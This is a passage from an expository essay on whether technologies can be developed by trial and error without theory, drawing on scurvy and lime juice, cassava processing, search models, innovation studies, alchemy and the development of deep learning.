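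- fresh lemon juice: 28 × 0.45 ≈ 13 mg
- fresh lime juice: 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3 mg

The lemon ration was therefore barely large enough to prevent scurvy, and the same amount of lime juice was too little. The juice sailors actually drank was even worse, because suppliers had left it in open tanks and pumped it through copper pipes.

Spoiled wine smells bad, but sailors had no similar way to tell that their lime juice was too weak to prevent scurvy. Scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a poor diet, and steamships had made voyages that long rare, so the crews who drank the juice would have stayed well without it.

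### The Nares expedition

In 1875 George Nares took two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, to look for a way to the North Pole. Both carried plenty of lime juice. After a winter in the ice he sent out sledging parties, and within five weeks half the men in the northern party were sick with scurvy. Idle Words reports that some of the men who had stayed on board and taken their juice every day fell ill too.

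According to a House of Commons question recorded in Hansard in June 1877, an Admiralty committee blamed the scurvy on the lack of lime juice in the sledge rations. Nares rejected this, and the polar history website Freeze Frame says that diaries show the sledges did carry some lime juice. The committee's explanation also failed to account for the cases on the ships. Temperance campaigners blamed rum, and *A good advertisement for teetotalers* (Armston-Sheret, 2019) finds that the committee paid considerable attention to the expedition's drinking.

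On an earlier Arctic expedition, which left in 1850, the *Investigator* carried lemon juice, and its crew had no scurvy for more than two and a half years. But its surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, credited other things. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859), a notice of his book, lists dry decks, flannel next to the skin, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, for which "a musical band would be very useful". Both expeditions were recorded as having taken "lime juice", so the juice did not seem to explain the difference between them.

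### Tainted meat and heated milk

Doctors now trusted lime juice less and looked for another cause of scurvy. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97, the men who ate fresh polar bear stayed healthy without lime juice. The ship's crew refused the bear, ate tinned and salted meat, and took lime juice daily. They got scurvy, and two of them died. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat.

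The tainted-meat theory was reasonable at the time. Bacteriologists had recently explained cholera and tuberculosis, and the theory would explain both why people who ate bear meat stayed healthy and why the juice failed. A medical article, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), called the older view, that scurvy came from a lack of vegetable food, "an article of medical faith".

Koettlitz then went to the Antarctic with Robert Falcon Scott in 1901. Medical staff inspected every tin of food as it was opened, but a sledging party still came back with scurvy after three weeks. Fresh seal meat and some home-grown cress cured the men. Scott took this to mean that even carefully inspected tins could be tainted, so on his next sledge journey he replaced the preserved meat with seal, boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. If ptomaines had caused scurvy, boiled seal should have been safe. But the boiling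 destroyed the vitamin C, and Scott and both his companions got scurvy.

Applying a correct theory also caused trouble. In the late 19th century, people began heating cow's milk for babies to kill microbes, as Pasteur's work suggested. Chick reports that more babies got scurvy as the heating became more effective. The heat was also destroying something that the theory did not cover.

### Guinea pigs

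The Norwegian government, worried about a disease among its sailors, asked Axel Holst to investigate. In 1907 he and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only grain lost weight, bled, developed loose teeth and died, much like people with scurvy. Guinea pigs were a lucky choice because they are among the few animals that cannot make vitamin C, whereas rats can make it and would not have developed scurvy.

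Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented scurvy, and drying or long cooking made vegetables much less effective. Holst and Frølich also found that acid helps preserve the protective substance. The acid theory of scurvy was therefore partly right, although acid itself did not cure the disease.

A trial now took weeks and put no sailors at risk. During the First World War, Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London used guinea pigs to find the smallest daily dose of each food that would prevent scurvy. The dose was about 1.5 grams of raw cabbage or about 20 millilitres of carrot juice. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reported that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. A search of old records then revealed that the Navy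 had switched from lemons to limes more than 50 years earlier.

Chemists did not isolate vitamin C until 1932. Chick's group knew only that some unknown substance in food prevented scurvy, and had measured the doses required. That was enough to show that the lime juice gave poor protection. The Navy could have avoided its mistake without knowing the chemistry if it had had a faster test than a long voyage.

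### Making cassava safe to eat

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root from South America that hundreds of millions of people now eat as a staple. The bitter varieties can release dangerous amounts of cyanide. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, explain that the plant stores a compound called linamarin inside its cells, apart from the enzyme that breaks it down. When an animal bites the root, or a cook grates it, the two mix:

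linamarin → acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

The cook has to let this reaction run before the meal so that the cyanide escapes into the air or water. In Kahemba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, women soak the roots for three or four nights, dry them in the sun for a day or two, and pound them into flour. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch stand for a couple of days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work, and their tradition includes no knowledge of the chemistry.

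The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the Tukanoans a well-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The early steps remove the bitterness and most of the cyanide, so anyone who skipped them would soon taste the difference or feel ill. The remaining cyanide can cause goitre or nerve damage, but only after years. A cook who left out the final wait would save time, and her family would seem healthy. She probably wouldn't know of anyone who had been poisoned, because the full method prevents it.

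Henrich concludes that individuals could hardly have learned the value of the last step from experience. He thinks natural selection favoured people who put their "faith in cultural inheritance" ahead of their own judgement, which let groups build up useful customs that no member could justify.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin offer the simpler explanation that Tukanoan cooks may be waiting for the flavour, with safety as a side effect. Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, told them that the final wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, both of which people like. The wait takes time but not effort. Mercier and Morin accept, however, that people could have acquired the taste because of the custom.

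This is a good objection to the idea that the cooks are copying blindly, but the method would be just as fragile if taste guided them. A cook who wanted only the sour flavour would have no reason to refuse a quicker way of getting it, and she could not taste whether any cyanide remained.

### Poisonings

Konzo is a permanent paralysis of the legs that begins suddenly after weeks of eating badly processed cassava and little protein. Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 reported cases in Africa up to 2009, and mention an unofficial figure of 100,000 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000. Outbreaks tend to follow drought, war or heavy trading, when people shorten the processing.

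More than 1,000 people in northern Mozambique developed konzo during a drought in 1981, and health workers at first suspected a virus. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated, wrote that the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. This fits Henrich's point that a method's success keeps people from seeing the reason for it. Mercier replied that raw cassava also makes people ill quickly, so the case provides little evidence about the less obvious final steps.

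The method can also fail during a drought, even when people follow it exactly. A cassava plant short of water produces more linamarin, sometimes more than the traditional processing can remove.

Henrich also argues that Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa without the Amazonian processing methods, and that Africans are still being poisoned as a result. The evidence for this is weaker. A LessWrong comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, raises the possibility that Tukanoans instead evolved a better ability to get rid of cyanide. African cooks also have several effective methods. Diet matters too, because the body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (2015) reports that in three outbreaks, people of the same ethnic group who lived only 5 km away and ate more fish or game had almost no konzo.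 Hunger probably explains more of the poisonings than not knowing how to process cassava.

Researchers who understood the chemistry added a short new step, the "wetting method", in which the cook dampens the flour and spreads it out for a few hours so that more of the cyanide escapes. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (2015) found that 30–40% of households took it up in two Mozambican villages, compared with 68–94% in Congolese villages. Konzo was appearing every year in that part of the Congo, whereas the Mozambican villages had normal rain and few or no new cases, so people there saw little reason to use it.

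### Copying and substituting

Someone without a theory can't tell which features of a recipe matter. Copying all of them works as long as the ingredients and conditions stay the same, but changing one may make the recipe fail. Lind heated the fruit juice, and the Navy switched to a different acidic fruit. In about 1720, officials in Vienna sent dried herbs to an Austrian army that had scurvy, and thousands of soldiers died because drying had destroyed the vitamin C. British authorities made the same mistake with dried vegetables in the First World War.

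Trial and error could in principle have identified the features that mattered. But a navy testing ten of them on sailors, one at a time for six months each, would have needed five years and had to keep the men away from fresh food throughout.

Theory did not always improve on custom, however. People who believed that acid prevented scurvy thought limes were a good substitute for lemons, and Scott relied on boiled seal because he accepted the ptomaine theory. According to *Who was James Lind?*, Lind himself was reluctant to recommend treatments without understanding how they worked. Lemon juice had protected a crew more than 300 years before anyone isolated vitamin C, and a navy that ignored every theory and copied that ship would have saved many lives.

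Comparing limes with lemons didn't require a theory either. In 1860 a naval surgeon could have given lemon juice to some scurvy patients and lime juice to others, just as Lind had compared six remedies. Apparently nobody made a careful comparison until Chick's group did it with guinea pigs and monkeys.

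## When trial and error is enough: search models and experiments

Harriette Chick's group could compare limes with lemons because trials on guinea pigs were short and safe. Whether people can find a technique without a theory depends on several factors, including the length of each trial, and a simple model shows how these factors combine.

### Sixty trials or a million

Suppose a recipe has six steps, each with ten possible settings, such as ten temperatures or ten soaking times. Only one setting is right for each step, so only one of the 10⁶ (one million) possible recipes works properly.

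If the cook can judge each step alone, she tries the ten settings for the first step, keeps the best one and moves on to the second. She needs at most 6 × 10 = 60 trials. If she sees no result until all six settings are right, each failure rules out only one recipe, and she may need a million trials. At one trial a day, the first search takes at most two months, and the second takes about 1,400 years on average.

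The cook has no theory in either case. She succeeds in the first because she gets intermediate feedback.

Most real recipes fall somewhere in between, because the best setting for one step often depends on another. If the steps come in pairs that the cook has to get right together, each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. The number of trials rises quickly as the groups get larger:

| Steps the cook has to get right together | Most trials needed |
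|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Three pairs | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Two groups of three | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 |
| All six | 1,000,000 |

Interacting steps can also mislead someone who gets plenty of feedback. A loaf might be decent after an hour in a cool oven but much better after half an hour in a hot one. Raising only the heat burns the bread and shortening only the time leaves it raw, so a baker who changes one thing at a time will conclude that the first recipe was the best.

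MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares trial and error to walking uphill in fog, where height stands for how well a design works. Anyone who keeps climbing reaches the top of a mountain like Fuji, but in the Alps they usually end up on a minor peak. Silicon is an extreme example of interaction, since an impurity of 10 parts in a billion can change its electrical resistance more than 10,000-fold.

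The number of trials a technology needs matters only in relation to how many people can afford to run. Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape for the electric light, which was practical because each trial was cheap and could be judged by how long the bulb stayed lit. Drug companies can also test huge numbers of compounds cheaply, but only on cells, which are a poor guide to how a drug will work in a patient. They often don't learn that a drug has failed until they run an expensive clinical trial.

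A large population can share the work. A thousand households each making one trial a day would get through a million recipes in less than three years, as long as they didn't repeat each other's failures and everyone copied the household that succeeded. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on culture, reports that groups are more likely to build up improvements when they can teach or talk to each other, and when they are larger or partly connected.

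Pre-existing machinery removes steps from the search. If natural processes already perform four of the six steps, only 100 recipes are left, and one cook can try them all in a few months, even without intermediate feedback.

Theory also makes the search smaller, even when it is incomplete. A theory that rules out half the settings for each step leaves 5⁶ = 15,625 recipes, one sixty-fourth of the original number. Miller had this kind of help in mind when he wrote that science "proscribes".

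### Wine and the bomb in the model

Wine-making was easy to develop by trial and error because yeast carried out most of the steps, and many households could cheaply experiment with the rest and taste each batch as it progressed.

Finding a working bomb design by trial and error was hard in all these ways. The builders had to get the isotope, its purity, the quantity and the speed of assembly right together. No natural process did any of this for them, partial success was invisible, and each full trial was hugely expensive.

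The model makes the bomb look easier to build than it was, because it assumes the searcher starts with a list of steps and settings. Nobody in 1900 could have put "proportion of uranium-235" on that list. The list came from physics, and people also learned from physics how to count neutrons, which gave them the missing feedback.

This partly answers Miller's objection that Deutsch and Ladyman never say what distinguishes the technologies that needed theory. Theory becomes necessary in practice when the search is too large for the number of trials people can run. But people can usually count the steps, and see how they interact, only after someone has succeeded, so this answer is better at explaining past inventions than at predicting new ones.

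### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible configurations.

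Two things determine how fast the wheel rolls. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin. But it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the bottom of the slope, which means moving one or two weights outwards. The best design is a compromise between the two.

The participants were young adults from universities in Lille, arranged in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel go faster, then passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next person. They earned more money if their own wheels and their successor's were fast. After the five attempts, each person predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

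Across 14 chains, the wheels improved a great deal:

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap to that speed in only 25 attempts each. Understanding didn't improve. Random guessing would score about 3.3, so the participants started with a little understanding but passed none of it on.

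In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. This made no clear difference to the speeds. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only six got both. The other 18 got irrelevant theories. People who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than people who had inherited no theory.

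The acid theory of scurvy misled people in a similar way. In a follow-up that the University of Toulouse Capitole lists under 2025, the same researchers and Richard McElreath argue that social learning preserves useless theories as well as useful ones, because both kinds narrow what learners try.

The experiment is good evidence that improvement does not require understanding, but the task was well suited to trial and error. The experimenters had already built a wheel that worked and chosen the four things to vary. Every attempt was free and took less than a minute to roll, and participants saw the wheel's exact speed each time. They also had useful intuitions from the start, since they tended to put the centre of mass in roughly the right quarter of the wheel. This was close to the toy model's sixty-trial search. The experiment is little evidence of whether people could have invented the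 wheel by trial and error, or improved one that moved only when all four weights were right.

### Replies to the wheel experiment

The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reported in 2021 that understanding did improve along with the wheel. They think technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects act on each other, is important for building up technology over generations. A person can reason this way without being able to put a theory into words. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a critical look at the versions of the experiment, places Osiurak's team among researchers who regard such reasoning as the key to improving technical systems.

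The two results conflict on whether understanding rises, but even the second doesn't show that improvement requires better understanding. People might understand a wheel better because they have seen faster ones, in which case the improvement came first. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, which cites both experiments, treats the role of causal understanding as an open question, and that seems fair.

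*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a different reply, arguing that people who copy without understanding get into trouble when the materials or the task change. The Navy's change to limes is an example. The wheel experiment could not test this claim, because the track and the weights were the same for everyone.

Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood looked for evidence outside the laboratory. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes their work with the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who hunt with bows. Designing a bow involves many trade-offs, such as limb length: longer limbs are less likely to break, but they are heavier and waste more energy. The researchers interviewed skilled Hadza bow-makers about these trade-offs and compared their answers with the results of engineering tests.

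The bow-makers understood only some of the trade-offs. In SpaceWar's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Boyd concludes that complex technologies can evolve "with only partial causal understanding". Harris adds that makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of certain key features.

The interviews show that people can keep making a very good bow without fully understanding it, but not how much its original developers understood, since today's makers inherited the design. Partial understanding may have helped those developers a great deal, because in the toy model a theory that rules out half the settings for each variable cuts the search by more than 98%.

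### When science helps inventors

If theory matters most when parts interact, inventors should gain most from science when they work with such parts. *Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) tests this with US patents. It treats an invention as a combination of components and examines when scientific knowledge helps people find good combinations.

They needed a way to measure how strongly the components of an invention depend on each other. The US Patent Office sorted patents into a very large number of narrow subclasses, and Fleming and Sorenson treated each subclass as a component. They reasoned that a component which inventors have combined with many others must be easy to combine. So they gave each one an ease score:

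ease = number of different subclasses it has appeared with ÷ number of earlier patents in it

The interdependence of an invention is then:

interdependence = number of components ÷ sum of their ease scores

Suppose two components have each appeared in 100 earlier patents. If each has been combined with 80 other components, both have an ease score of 0.8, and an invention that combines them has an interdependence of 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25. If each has been combined with only five others, the scores are 0.05 and the interdependence is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

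They checked whether each patent cited scientific publications to measure whether its inventors had used science, and counted how often later patents cited it to measure how useful the invention was. Citing science was associated with more useful inventions mainly when the components were highly interdependent, and made little difference when they were easy to combine.

Fleming and Sorenson suggest that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, steers them away from fruitless ones, and encourages them to carry on after failures. Fermi's group, for example, built piles that didn't work but carried on because its measurements showed progress.

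The pattern fits the toy model well, but the evidence is indirect. A component may have few partners because nobody has wanted to combine it with others. Companies whose inventors read scientific journals may also have more money or better engineers. Inventors nearly always patent only what they think is worth patenting, so the data leave out most failures.

Science seems to have contributed more to making the inkjet printer a reliable product than to producing the original idea. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, IBM, Xerox and others spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing but got fragile, unreliable machines, because the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heaters and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected each other. The article attributes Hewlett-Packard's success to an understanding of the physics of superheated liquids. But it also reports that John Vaught,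 a technician, made the first breakthrough, and that his colleagues then went to the physics journals to find out how bubbles form.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to measure how much basic research had contributed to technology and got opposite answers. The Department of Defense released the first results of its study in 1966. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and two naval mines.

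Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced. They identified new ideas that had improved it and traced each idea to the people who first had and tested it. They found 710 of these ideas, which they called "events". About 91% were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, were undirected basic research, work done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

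Scientists were unhappy with this, and so was the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research. It commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), traced the history of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas). It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which scientists had done without regard to its use. About 70% of the events in these histories were research of this kind.

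The studies looked back over very different periods. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, or roughly the 20 years before each system. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) gives the share of TRACES events that scientists had already completed at different dates:

| Years before the innovation | Nonmission research completed | Mission-oriented research completed |
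|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A study that ignored everything more than 20 years old would miss 70% of the nonmission research but only 38% of the mission-oriented research. The Hindsight teams found a similar difference in timing. Directed research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more, and much of it would have been too old to count.

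But the time window can't explain the whole difference between TRACES and Hindsight. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are nonmission research. A 20-year limit would leave 30% of those, or 21. If the other 30 events were excluded at the same rate as mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to roughly half, still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

The way Hindsight counted events probably explains much of the rest. Because the teams listed only what was new since the previous weapon, they left out any science that both weapons relied on, such as Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. They also gave every event the same weight. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that the transistor, one of the few events from basic science, counted no more than a small improvement to a single missile.

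TRACES had problems too. It covered only five innovations, all of them new civilian technologies likely to have recent roots in science, and a different team classified the events for each one. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine also defends Hindsight's 20-year limit because, going back in time, the number of events fell sharply well before the limit. This defence isn't very strong, because the TRACES events from nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period Hindsight didn't cover.

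Both agencies stood to benefit from the answer they got. Still, the Defense Department's report is more careful than its reputation suggests. It denies that its findings count against fundamental science. It adds that people looking for a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, and that a search for new power sources would not have led to the atomic nucleus without the work of Curie, Fermi and others.

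The results are easier to reconcile if building a technology and improving it need different knowledge. Hindsight mostly studied improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES studied the first versions of new things. Undirected research may well matter more for the first version. But neither study shows that it was necessary, because tracing an invention back to earlier research doesn't show whether people could have managed without that research.

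### The searches that failed

Hindsight and TRACES both started from technologies that worked, as do most lists of things people invented without theory. This creates survivorship bias, because successes stay in use and get into the history books, while most failed searches leave no record. If people tried to make a thousand things without theory and succeeded with fifty, the list of fifty would look impressive, but it would be a poor reason to expect the next attempt to work.

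The alchemists' attempt to make gold is one failure that did leave records. For well over a thousand years, people in Egypt, the Islamic world and Europe tried to turn cheaper metals into gold. They had skilled workers, good furnaces and sometimes royal money. But a lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical procedures don't change the number of protons. In the toy model, this is like searching through a million recipes when none of them works.

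The alchemists also had misleading feedback. Heating copper with zinc ore makes brass, which is yellow and shiny, so an alchemist could easily think he was getting closer to making gold. Judging by taste could mislead cassava cooks in a similar way.

Some alchemists who tried to make gold discovered other things instead. Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in Hamburg in about 1669 by boiling down large quantities of urine. Johann Friedrich Böttger, whom the ruler of Saxony had locked up to make gold for him, helped to work out how to make hard porcelain. Both discoveries now count as successes for trial and error, although each came out of a failed search.

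Physicists can turn lead into gold. In 2025 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that lead nuclei passing very close to each other in its largest accelerator sometimes lose three protons and become gold. This made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold between 2015 and 2018. The theory that explains why the alchemists failed also explains what turning lead into gold requires and why it won't be profitable.

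Survivorship bias also affects the argument that theory comes first. People who make this argument tend to cite the bomb and the transistor and leave out cases where the theory was available but the technology didn't follow, such as Miller's examples of efficient fuel cells and an HIV vaccine. A fair comparison would need to count failures with and without theory, and nobody seems to have a good count of either.

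A searcher without theory also has trouble knowing when to give up. After 10,000 failures, the right recipe might be the next one or might not exist. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. He was as good a scientist as anyone alive, but nobody in his time knew enough about matter to tell him he should stop.

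## Deep learning: capable AI without a theory of intelligence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, and critics have repeated the comparison ever since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to work on safe AI, used it in 2008 to criticize people who hoped to build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, but by 2025 he was warning that they might well succeed.

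### Artificial addition

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who can add by instinct but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators are lookup tables that experts fill in one sum at a time. The tables only cover numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 + 200 returns "Error: Outrange". The best specialists think it will be a century before a machine can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

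Everybody in the story has a plan for getting machines to do arithmetic without finding out what addition is. Some want a machine that picks up number facts by reading the Web. Others want to evolve an adder, copy a brain, or wait for more computing power. One suggests training neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, to do arithmetic "without we, our creators, ever understanding how".

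The example suits Yudkowsky's argument very well because someone who understands columns and carrying needs only the 100 sums of single digits. A table for the numbers from 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 sums, and a table for numbers up to a million needs about a trillion. Yudkowsky writes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and concludes that people who see no reason why their idea should fail usually just don't know the obstacles.

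In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) he listed five plans that people had seriously proposed for AI:

- run the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- type in a huge number of common-sense facts
- copy a human brain part by part
- evolve AI by simulated natural selection

He conceded that copying a brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, though simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He did not concede this about neural networks, which were the closest of the five approaches to what AI companies ended up doing.

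Some of his readers were less sure that insight was the answer. Will Pearson expected a lot of "parameter tweaking that we don't understand". Another commenter pointed out that some systems may just be a mass of details. The LessWrong reader who objected in 2012 that people can build things they don't understand had good evidence by then. A deep neural network had won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin that autumn.

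Neural networks have since learned to add, much as the researcher in the story proposed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 20 makes 7. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the others, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got nearly all the others right too. Nanda's team then analysed the network and found that it was turning the numbers into angles and combining them with trigonometric identities, a method that works for any pair and that nobody had given it. A rule for carrying would have taken far less computation, but the people in the story didn't have one.

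### Rahimi's charge of alchemy and LeCun's reply

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an old paper he had written with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience. Synced (2017), a trade publication, reported the speech and credited Isaac Newton with helping to replace alchemy, although Newton himself practised alchemy for decades.

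In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they wanted better experiments more than mathematical theory. They thought too many researchers just tried things until something beat the benchmark. One result was that engineers had adjusted their networks to suit the standard training method, so a method that trained them faster could make them perform worse on new data. A baker who changes only the oven temperature runs into the same interaction problem. Rahimi and Recht also pointed to cases in which changing only the order in which a computer added numbers had led to very different networks. Another of their examples turned out to be an ordinary bug in which the software rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and then divided by zero.

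In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers' inventions had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding": the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science.

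LeCun's list is weaker than it looks because it leaves out relevant theories that came before some of these inventions. Newcomen's engine came before thermodynamics but after the discovery of air pressure. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

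LeCun's better evidence is the history of his own field. He says researchers gave up on neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer. They turned to methods that came with proofs, which he compares to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods were important and said the real problem was teaching. Newcomers saw complete working systems but no small, well-understood parts to learn from, so it all looked like magic. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, accepted LeCun's point for anyone with a practical goal, but said that someone who wants to understand the subject may do well to start with problems that existing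 theory can handle. By then the two sides disagreed about little except whether the word "alchemy" was rude.

### Choosing a score instead of a mechanism

Deep learning means training large neural networks by automatically adjusting their numerical parameters until their outputs score well. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which rates loan applicants. It has ten layers of 128 "neurons", each of which does a simple calculation and passes the result to every neuron in the next layer. This gives about 147,000 connections (9 × 128 × 128), each with a weight that the program can change.

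The programmers feed the program millions of old cases that human assessors have rated. They measure how far the program's rating is from the human one, and the program changes its weights slightly to reduce the error. With other data, the same program could have learned to guess people's favourite films. When the program gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550 and the bank refuses her a mortgage, the bank can show her every calculation but can't tell her what in her history led to that score.

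The usual way of changing the weights is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how quickly the error rises as the weight increases. Suppose a network should turn 2 into 6 and has a single weight, *w*, which multiplies the input. The error is (2*w* − 6)² and its slope is 4(2*w* − 6). If *w* starts at 1, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, the correct value.

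Anybody could have solved this one-weight example directly, but the same procedure also works with billions of weights, where nobody could. A method called backpropagation finds all the slopes together, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. After every trial, someone training a network learns which way to move every weight, while the cook in the sixty-trial search learned about one step of her recipe at a time.

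The error also shrinks gradually. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The usual error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. If that probability rises from 10% to 20%, the error falls from 2.3 to 1.6, so developers can measure improvement while the predictions are still poor. A wine-maker gets this kind of intermediate feedback from half-fermented juice, but getting it from half a critical mass of uranium requires a neutron counter.

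### What the engineers understand

AI engineers know much more about what they are doing than ancient wine-makers did. AI chips depend on semiconductor physics, and gradient descent is ordinary calculus. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing in the training process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step. Ancient wine-makers couldn't see the yeast cells at all. Training is still hard to understand because there are so many weights, all affecting each other.

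Engineers also have measured regularities, of which scaling laws are the most important. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, more data and a larger network. For computing power, *C*, the relationship was roughly:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. These gains are small for the computing power used, but they are dependable enough that companies could use them to plan expensive training runs.

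Nobody knows why the exponent has the value it does. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict it from the data and the design of the network. Scaling laws therefore resemble Lilienthal's table of lift, which did not show where it would fail. They also predict only the average error, so a company could forecast that its next model will predict text better without knowing whether it can write a working program.

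Theory has helped more with choosing the step size. In most networks the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider, so engineers had to search for it again whenever they built a bigger model. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network's settings so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one, much as Durand and Lesley used three-foot propellers to predict the performance of nine-foot ones. The mathematics strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the rescaling works so well on real ones.

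### Bridges and breeders

None of this is a theory of intelligence, and some researchers think AGI will need one, or at least a good part of one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that people will first make AGI by combining several deep ideas about intelligence, and that they probably didn't have all of them yet. He put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, with even odds by about 2075, but said these were very rough guesses.

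Much of his essay responds to a view he often encountered, that AGI could arrive at any time because nothing was blocking it any longer. He replied that "Bridges don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them". Somebody has to work out how to make a bridge stand up. He was also unpersuaded by claims that AI "just needs" memory, or practice against itself, because the version of an idea that researchers have working may be much weaker than the version they imagine.

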